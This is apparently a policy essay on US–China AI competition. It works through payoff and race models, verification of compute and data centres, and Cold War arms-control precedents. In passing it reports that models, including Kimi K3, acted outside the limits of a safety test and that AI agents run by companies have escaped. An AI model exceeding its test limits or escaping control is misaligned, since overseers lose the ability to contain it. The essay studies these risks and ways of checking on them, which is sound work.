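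Let p be the probability that the other country shows restraint. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when 4p is more than 1 + 2p, that is, when p is above 1/2.

Early warning lowers this requirement. If one side restrains itself while its rival races, but finds out in time to recover some ground, it might get 0.5 instead of 0. The expected payoff from restraint is then 4p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 3.5p, which exceeds the 1 + 2p expected from racing when p is above 1/3. The warning makes mistaken trust less damaging, even though the rival is no more honest than before.

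Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. If racing while the other holds back scores 5, the expected score from racing is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always one point more than the 4p expected from restraint. Both countries therefore race and score 1 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each score if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and even complete trust does not solve it, because a country certain of the other's restraint still prefers 5 to 4.

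Detecting cheating can solve this problem. Suppose the other side detects secret racing with probability q and then races too, which reduces the cheat's payoff to 1. Cheating on a restrained rival then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint when q is above 1/4. This low probability is enough because undetected cheating gains only one point over restraint, while detected cheating loses three.

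A 25% chance of detection is enough only if a country is certain that its rival will show restraint. If a country that shows restraint but is deceived still gets 0, restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/(4q), where p is the probability that the rival shows restraint and q is the probability of detection. With a 50% chance of detection, a country has to think its rival is more likely than not to show restraint. With certain detection, it only has to think the probability is above 25%.

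### What the payoffs stand for

The difference between 4 and 1 represents how dangerous an unrestrained race would be, which is disputed. If frontier AI is nearly harmless, two racing countries lose little, and Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" makes sense. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest a larger loss for both countries. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended limits of a safety test, as American models had.

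Whether the payoff for racing alone is 3 or 5 depends on what the winner gets. Trump made the case for 5 when he posted in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The case for 3 is that rivals would catch up within months, or that an out-of-control system would harm its makers too.

The payoff of 0 is what each side fears if it holds back alone. Washington would lose its lead, and Beijing would stay behind while export controls remained in force. The incident channel might raise this payoff slightly by warning of a rival's accidents, but it would not reveal a secret project. The dispute over motives is about p. McGuire thinks China would use talks to catch up, and Chinese scholars think the United States would use them to stay ahead.

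### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

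If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if this value reaches 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. In the model, halving the enmity removes the risk.

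Information makes the outcome worse. In the same two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities as well. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a limited argument against transparency, because the teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other or make an agreement.

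Later authors mostly disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down for safety loses security by this definition, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for disaster, which is largely why the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

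Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, a race for it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

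*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for both games, despite its title. In its model, two identical countries each choose once between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one, and exactly one of them builds AGI. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of haste, both tend to speed up. If the perceived risks are greater, both may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These models agree on the logic, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the danger because each takes it as an assumption.

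### Unequal rivals

Real countries are not identical. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage and how bad a catastrophe would be:

- **Harmony.** Catastrophe would be so bad that both pause.
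- **Trust.** Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears pausing alone.
- **Preemption.** Both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier when the winner stands to gain less and when there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited. The 15% figure is their own reading of expert surveys. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

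The model partly supports McGuire's case for a wider American lead, since near-equality is the most dangerous position. But a wider lead could also produce subversion, in which China keeps racing while the United States holds back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this is a real possibility. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but added to a personal risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour helped to drive unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk did not fully explain them.

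The experiment tested volunteers rather than governments. It may also understate the problem, because the risk fell only on the person who took it. A developer has less reason to be careful when its mistakes would hurt everybody than when it alone would suffer. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, also assumes that the risk falls only on whoever takes it.

### Speed of detection

In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model rivals who can watch and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and further progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where more progress is not worth the risk even to a firm whose rival has already stopped. If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped,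 stopping first achieves little, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Trust also matters in this model. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both firms always race to disaster. At medium levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow, pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and either outcome is possible at intermediate levels of risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but a delay between building a model and revealing it makes pacing harder because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a good reason for an agreement to cover models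 that companies use internally as well as those they release. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when a treaty would survive. They set the value of keeping it at 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. The expected value of cheating is the value of winning the race multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the first cheater's chance of winning. The treaty is stable if that is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an open race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the treaty holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50%, since the other side can respond at once.

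The same formula shows why the leading country may refuse to sign. A country with an 80% chance of winning and a prize of 1.5 would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leading country. In 2026 that would mean China making concessions to the United States, the reverse of "chips for safety". They also admit that states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more tempting than the formula implies.

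### A third country and many companies

Restraint becomes harder with each additional player whose cooperation is essential. In the version of the worked game where racing alone is worth 3, suppose restraint is worth 4 only if everybody restrains. If there are two other countries and each independently restrains with probability p, restraint is the better choice only when p × p is above 1/2, which means p must be above 71%. With ten other countries, p must be above 93%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

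Russia is essential in this sense to an agreement on nuclear command, but not yet to one on frontier models, because it is too far behind to spoil that agreement by racing alone. Any third country could still weaken an agreement by renting out chips to companies that want to avoid it.

The number of companies developing AI may be less of an obstacle to agreement than it looks, because a government can bind all the companies in its territory with one law. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. But few of these programmes can afford to train a frontier model.

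Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that companies cannot slow down because they compete with other companies, and countries cannot impose restraint because they compete with other countries. Two governments could solve both problems by agreeing on the same rule and enforcing it at home, but each would have to convince the other that it was enforcing the rule.

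### What inspectors can count

AI chips are the easiest thing to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies supply the special memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre.

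Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Electricity use and cooling equipment can reveal large data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits into a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A government that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips, and perhaps as many as 100,000.

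Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the rule. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korean rules and Chinese guidance both set the threshold for the most powerful models at around 10²⁶ calculations in training. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach that threshold, and one with 1,000 would take almost eight years. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on such a threshold today, although a well-hidden site could evade them.

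Better algorithms will weaken the check. Once a developer can build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the 1,000-chip site could build one in 290 days. The November 2026 American rule on rented chips already applies at roughly 750 H100s, well below what satellites can reliably find, so enforcing it depends on company records and informants.

### What is hard to see

Algorithms leave almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody can find every group of eight chips in the world. Testing an idea at full scale takes many more, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the research at that stage.

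Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible checks on forbidden research, from whistleblowers and search warrants to AI systems that read a company's code. Researchers are easier to monitor than ideas because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. That advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

It is also hard to tell what a known data centre is doing, because from outside, training a forbidden model looks much like serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a company's declared work is what the company says it is, and that no large undeclared work is going on elsewhere. The paper describes six methods designed for operations that use thousands of chips for months.

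| Method | Access it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A chip design that both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Devices inside the data centre that both sides have examined | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running samples of declared work | Sensors on site and a small computer cluster that both sides trust | Needs development |
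| Whistleblower programmes | A safe way for staff to report | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | The host government's consent | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | None | In use, with uncertain results |

The first three methods probably need much more research before they can withstand cyber-experts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that avoids part of this difficulty by monitoring only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device computes a short code, or "fingerprint", from all the traffic and records the time. If questions arise later, the owner has to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Inspectors would not need to trust the chips or store the owner's secrets.

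If neither side trusts any monitoring, they can still switch chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this last resort, in which rival inspectors confirm that the hardware has no power. This is easy to check, but the owner also loses all the legitimate work the chips could do.

The worked game suggests that verification does not have to be perfect. Suppose a secret project has 50 staff, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%, above the 25% needed in the game. But staff who were picked by a government for loyalty, or who fear prison, do not act independently, and the real chance could be close to zero. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading checks.

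Detection also has to come early. If an inspector discovers a forbidden model only after its owner has used it to gain a decisive lead, the cheat keeps the payoff of 5.

### Safety work that rivals can share

American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They examine four areas of joint work for four dangers: cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

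| Area | Main danger | Safer form of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner builds in a hidden way to cheat; inspectors learn about hardware | Open designs, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols and good practice | A state shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Writing down what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses shared computers for other purposes or tampers with them | General software for running tests |
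| Tests of models | Methods that reveal a model's full abilities also help to improve it | Tests for false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be the safest areas. A way of proving how much computing a training run used does not improve the model, and a common definition of an "AI incident" reveals no secrets. They do not rule out the other two areas, but a test for hacking ability may require knowledge of real weaknesses in a country's networks.

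Bessent hopes the dialogue will compare ways of testing advanced models. The two governments could safely agree on when a company must test, what it must report and how inspectors confirm that a test took place, without exchanging test questions about hacking or biology. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest work may not be the most useful.

### Where the two positions overlap

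GCSP finds that governments with very different politics worry about the same four risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. DeepSeek's release policy covers all four. GCSP also finds growing support for testing models before release and for reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

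The overlap is smaller than the article suggests. The Chinese guidance is voluntary, like Trump's scheme. A Chinese regulator may count political criticism as manipulation, which no American government could accept in a treaty. The article also lists loss of control among "the four risks nobody disputes" but then calls it the most debated. The two governments are most likely to agree on hacking and biological weapons, because both want to keep these abilities from criminals and terrorists.

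Reddy is more cautious about what the two countries might do. He considers incident notices the most feasible step, followed by common testing methods and then rules on who may use the most capable models. Such rules would require customers to prove their identity, which conflicts with open weights because nobody can check who downloads them.

### Ranking the candidate agreements

Agreements are most promising when each side can easily check that the other is complying and loses little if the other cheats. The table lists the most promising first.

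| Agreement | How easily each side can check it | Cost of being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and testing protocols | Easily, since the texts are public | Almost none |
| Notices of serious AI incidents | Partly, because a victim may discover what nobody reported | Low |
| Human control over nuclear launches | Hardly at all | Low, because each side wants this for its own weapons anyway |
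| Delays for dangerous open-weight models | Easily, since publication is visible | Moderate, because nobody can recall the model |
| Tests of closed models before release | Only with access to the company | Moderate |
| A register of large data centres | By satellite for the largest sites | Moderate, because an honest register gives the rival a list of targets |
| A limit on the computing used in training | Only with inspectors or trusted devices on site | High |
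| A ban on some AI research | Hardly at all | Very high |

Common definitions rank above incident notices, the reverse of Reddy's order, because a channel is of little use until both sides agree on what to report. The pledge on nuclear launches ranks high, even though nobody can check it, because a country that keeps people in charge of its own missiles reduces the risk of accidental war whether or not its rival does the same. The pledge is therefore not a stag hunt. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei proposed at the Security Council, is similar. It would be very hard to check, and states have secretly broken the existing ban on biological weapons, but a country that keeps the promise gives up little that it should want.

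Delaying the release of open-weight models would be the easiest real sacrifice to verify. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model and can then test whether it exceeded the agreed level of hacking ability. Washington could balance the burden on Chinese companies by accepting tests of closed American models, but Chinese inspectors would need access to those models to confirm the results.

A limit on training could prevent more harm than anything above it in the table, but a side that cheated without being caught would also gain the most. Better monitoring devices would make such a limit more realistic. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices. Joint work on verification reveals relatively little about either side's models, so the two governments could start it before deciding whether they want a limit.

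## What earlier agreements between rivals achieved

Several agreements proposed for AI resemble ones that the United States made with the Soviet Union during the Cold War or has made with China since. The record of the older agreements includes what happened during crises and when one side had a reason to cheat.

| Earlier agreement | Closest proposal for AI | How each side could check on the other |
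|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | The US–China incident channel | By using the line |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules of behaviour for AI agents | Its own crews saw what the other navy did |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | No inspections |
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | A promise not to use AI to break into each other's companies | Private security firms counted break-ins |

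### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and at one point Kennedy's advisers had to choose between two contradictory letters. Neither government wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake, so they acted quickly. The United States proposed a direct line that December, the Soviet Union accepted the following April, and the line opened on 30 August 1963 (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). It connected teletype machines, which printed text, rather than telephones.

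The best-documented use of the Moscow–Washington hotline was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides and exchanged twenty messages. Lyndon Johnson tried to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was restraining Israel. Kosygin replied that Israel was still attacking Syria, and warned that Soviet military action might "bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson then sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

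Later American leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises". Miller is less enthusiastic and sees it as an inexpensive precaution, because leaders can use it to send threats as quickly as reassurance. The 1967 messages support Miller's view, although nobody can know how that June would have gone without them.

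Two later additions to the US-Soviet hotline may be more useful models for AI than the original line. In 1971 the two governments specified some of the events they would report over the hotline, such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, these centres exchange routine notifications and leave the hotline to heads of government. Their staff therefore get regular practice, which a line reserved for emergencies cannot provide.

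### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, a military line in 2008 and a line for cybercrime in 2016. To use the military line, one capital asks for a joint call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023).

On 1 April 2001, before the military line existed, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited about twelve hours to speak with the Chinese Foreign Ministry. It was a Sunday morning and there was "no one home", according to a diplomat's recollections published by ADST (2016), an American oral-history archive. Prueher told The Wire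 China (2026) that Chinese officials like to have "a pretty good game plan together" before they speak to anyone. China released the crew after eleven days.

The military line did not solve this problem. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. The Pentagon called, but "It just rang", a former adviser told Fortune. The two sides did not talk until about a day later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the United States, said Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings but put off anything sensitive.

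In autumn 2020, Chinese leaders feared that Donald Trump might start a conflict before the election. General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart by phone and assured him that no attack was coming. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) partly credits unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of the Chinese fears.

Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons for the silence in other crises. Chinese leaders think crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Junior officials cannot speak until the leadership has decided what to say, and direct contact with foreigners could bring accusations of foreign influence. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which a quick call might waste. But China's approach to hotlines varies by country. The Jamestown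 Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China avoids using its line with the Philippines but has agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy.

The 2020 call gave China information it badly wanted, while the 2023 call would have let Washington explain an act that Beijing considered an outrage. If the pattern holds for AI, China is more likely to accept a warning that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese power grid than to respond quickly when an American hospital needs help with a Chinese model. The risk researcher Christian Ruhl, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text line on which a junior official could confirm receiving a message without replying formally. This would suit AI incidents well, since engineers would need the addresses and passwords in writing anyway.

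### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly risked collisions to make each other give way, and sometimes bumped each other on purpose. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes at an American aircraft carrier, killing everyone on the bomber. According to McKinney's 2019 review of *Incidents at Sea*, a history by David Winkler, the Soviet side apparently feared that inexperienced young officers might start a superpower confrontation. Both navies also wanted to sail freely around the world.

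The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. It barred them from simulating attacks, launching objects towards passing ships or shining lights on another ship's bridge. The Federation of American Scientists lists three further provisions: three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports of incidents through naval attachés, and an annual meeting. The agreement needed no inspectors because each navy could watch the other's ships.

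Two years after the U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Improving relations may explain part of the decline. The agreement faced a harder test during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. No serious incident occurred between them.

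The annual meetings also continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy complained of eight Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County*, and its leaders considered postponing the next meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow could call a postponement a breach, and that the navy should seek redress at the meeting. The delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained, and the Americans changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

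The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were sailing close to Crimea to assert a legal right of passage. McKinney also criticises the evidence for the agreement's success, because Winkler interviewed nearly every important American but used almost no Russian sources. It is therefore unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault, or whether they sometimes risked collisions to send a message.

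China and the United States included many of the same provisions in a maritime agreement in January 1998, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but the Hainan collision still happened three years later. Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposes a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China. He argues that the two governments disagree about what American ships may do near China's coast, and that most of the harassment comes from vessels outside the Chinese navy. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop. A promise between navies would not have covered the cargo ships. Similarly, a US–China rule on AI agents that bound only the armed forces would not cover the companies that have run all the agents known to have escaped.

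### The Biological Weapons Convention

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November Richard Nixon ended the American programme. When American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text, they removed Britain's provisions for on-site inspection and its ban on research. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological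 Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme ever.

The programme stayed secret for a long time, even though so many people knew about it. The director of a major laboratory defected to Britain only in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors but let the talks on access fail, and three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

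Historians have not settled why Soviet leaders did this. One theory is that they were responding to a bungled American deception, in which a double agent told Moscow after 1969 that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If Soviet leaders believed this, they may have thought they were matching a rival that cheated. Leitenberg rejects the theory because the officials and scientists he interviewed did not support it, and the Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the deception. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

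The violation did less harm to the United States than one might expect, because Washington had decided to give up these weapons before the treaty existed. But a government with a hidden programme is much less likely to report accidents honestly. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, because the truth would have exposed the violation. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would have the same reason to lie if the model escaped.

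### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

For years, Chinese hackers stole designs and trade secrets from American companies. In summer 2015, news reports suggested that the Obama administration was about to impose sanctions, which would have spoiled Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. That September, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*. Ordinary espionage remained acceptable, so either government could justify hacking a defence contractor on national security grounds.

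Private security companies provided most of the public evidence on compliance. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or supported the Chinese state. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups over nearly three and a half years, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

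But most of that decline came before the pledge. It began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier, and FireEye attributed it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, argues that by naming Chinese military hackers, American prosecutors helped Xi find officers who were using state resources for private gain. On this view, the two governments' interests happened to coincide, and Washington did not coerce Beijing.

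The pledge may still have had some effect of its own. A later FireEye study, described in Lawfare, found that attacks on Western genetics research fell sharply after September 2015, although China considered the field a priority. By 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking the agreement, but also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since it was made, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

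Segal and Laskai give two explanations for the return of hacking. China may never have intended to stop, and may just have moved the work from easily detected military units to more skilful spies. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and lost interest once Trump imposed tariffs and investment restrictions. If the hackers merely became harder to detect, better monitoring would matter most for an AI agreement. If the promise depended on the wider relationship, a dispute over tariffs could end an AI pledge even if monitoring worked perfectly. Published counts of break-ins cannot settle which explanation is right, because a security company sees only some networks and does not count the break-ins it misses.

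### Pugwash and the scientists

The Pugwash conferences are a well-known predecessor of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They began in July 1957, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, to discuss nuclear weapons, and they still continue. Participants spoke as individuals, although Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to travel. Because the participants made no verifiable promises, historians judge the meetings by tracing particular ideas from them into government.

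In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would reveal underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea three months later, when he offered in a letter to Kennedy to accept such stations. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal.

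The conferences' influence on missile defence is more disputed. From 1964, American participants told Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would only make each side build more missiles. Kosygin was still arguing for such systems when he met Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists considerable credit for the Soviet change of mind. Sceptics reply that the cost and the American technical lead gave Moscow reason enough. The change of policy came eight years after the first conversations, which makes it much weaker evidence of influence than the 1962 case, when the same proposal appeared in the scientists' paper and the leader's letter within three months.

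The founding document of China's AI safety association borrowed from the dialogues' statements. As with the test ban, the general idea reached officials but the demanding part was dropped. That part was inspection in 1963 and registration of large models in 2025.

### How well the comparison holds

Some of these lessons apply less well to AI than to warships and missiles because companies develop most AI. The Soviet navy could order its captains to follow the 1972 rules, but the US and Chinese governments would have to bind civilian companies by law.

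AI also changes much faster than ships, which manoeuvre in much the same way from one decade to the next. That is why the rules of 1972 lasted. A yearly meeting on AI would be too infrequent, since a generation of models could appear between sessions. Governments can meet more often, but they cannot take eight years to reach an agreement, the time from the first Pugwash conversations on missile defence to the treaty. The hotline took only about eight months from the American proposal to the first working machines, so a simple agreement could be reached quickly enough.

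The difficulty of counting AI systems is a serious problem for agreements that set limits, but less of one for hotlines and rules of behaviour, which did not require either side to count the other's weapons. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but an AI model is a file, and checks on chips and data centres are only a partial substitute. Biological weapons are a closer comparison than missiles, because a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong reason not to rely on promises about what happens inside such buildings.

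AI's civilian value is the greatest obstacle to copying Cold War bans. The United States gave up biological weapons because it expected little benefit from them, whereas China and Russia want AI in their factories, hospitals and armies. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Governments never negotiated a ban on engines, but they did agree on rules for particular machines and uses. Horowitz's comparison is therefore an argument against limiting AI as if it were a single weapon, but a much weaker one against banning a particular use or requiring countries to report accidents.

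Some Chinese scholars reject the American–Soviet model for a different reason. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that China lacks the rough military parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had, so it cannot be as open in crisis negotiations. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Both were discussing military relations, but there is a similar imbalance in AI, where the United States has far more computing power. Their argument is a serious objection to inspections that would reveal China's weaknesses, but a weaker objection to incident notices, because the 2020 call worked even though the two armed forces were not equal.

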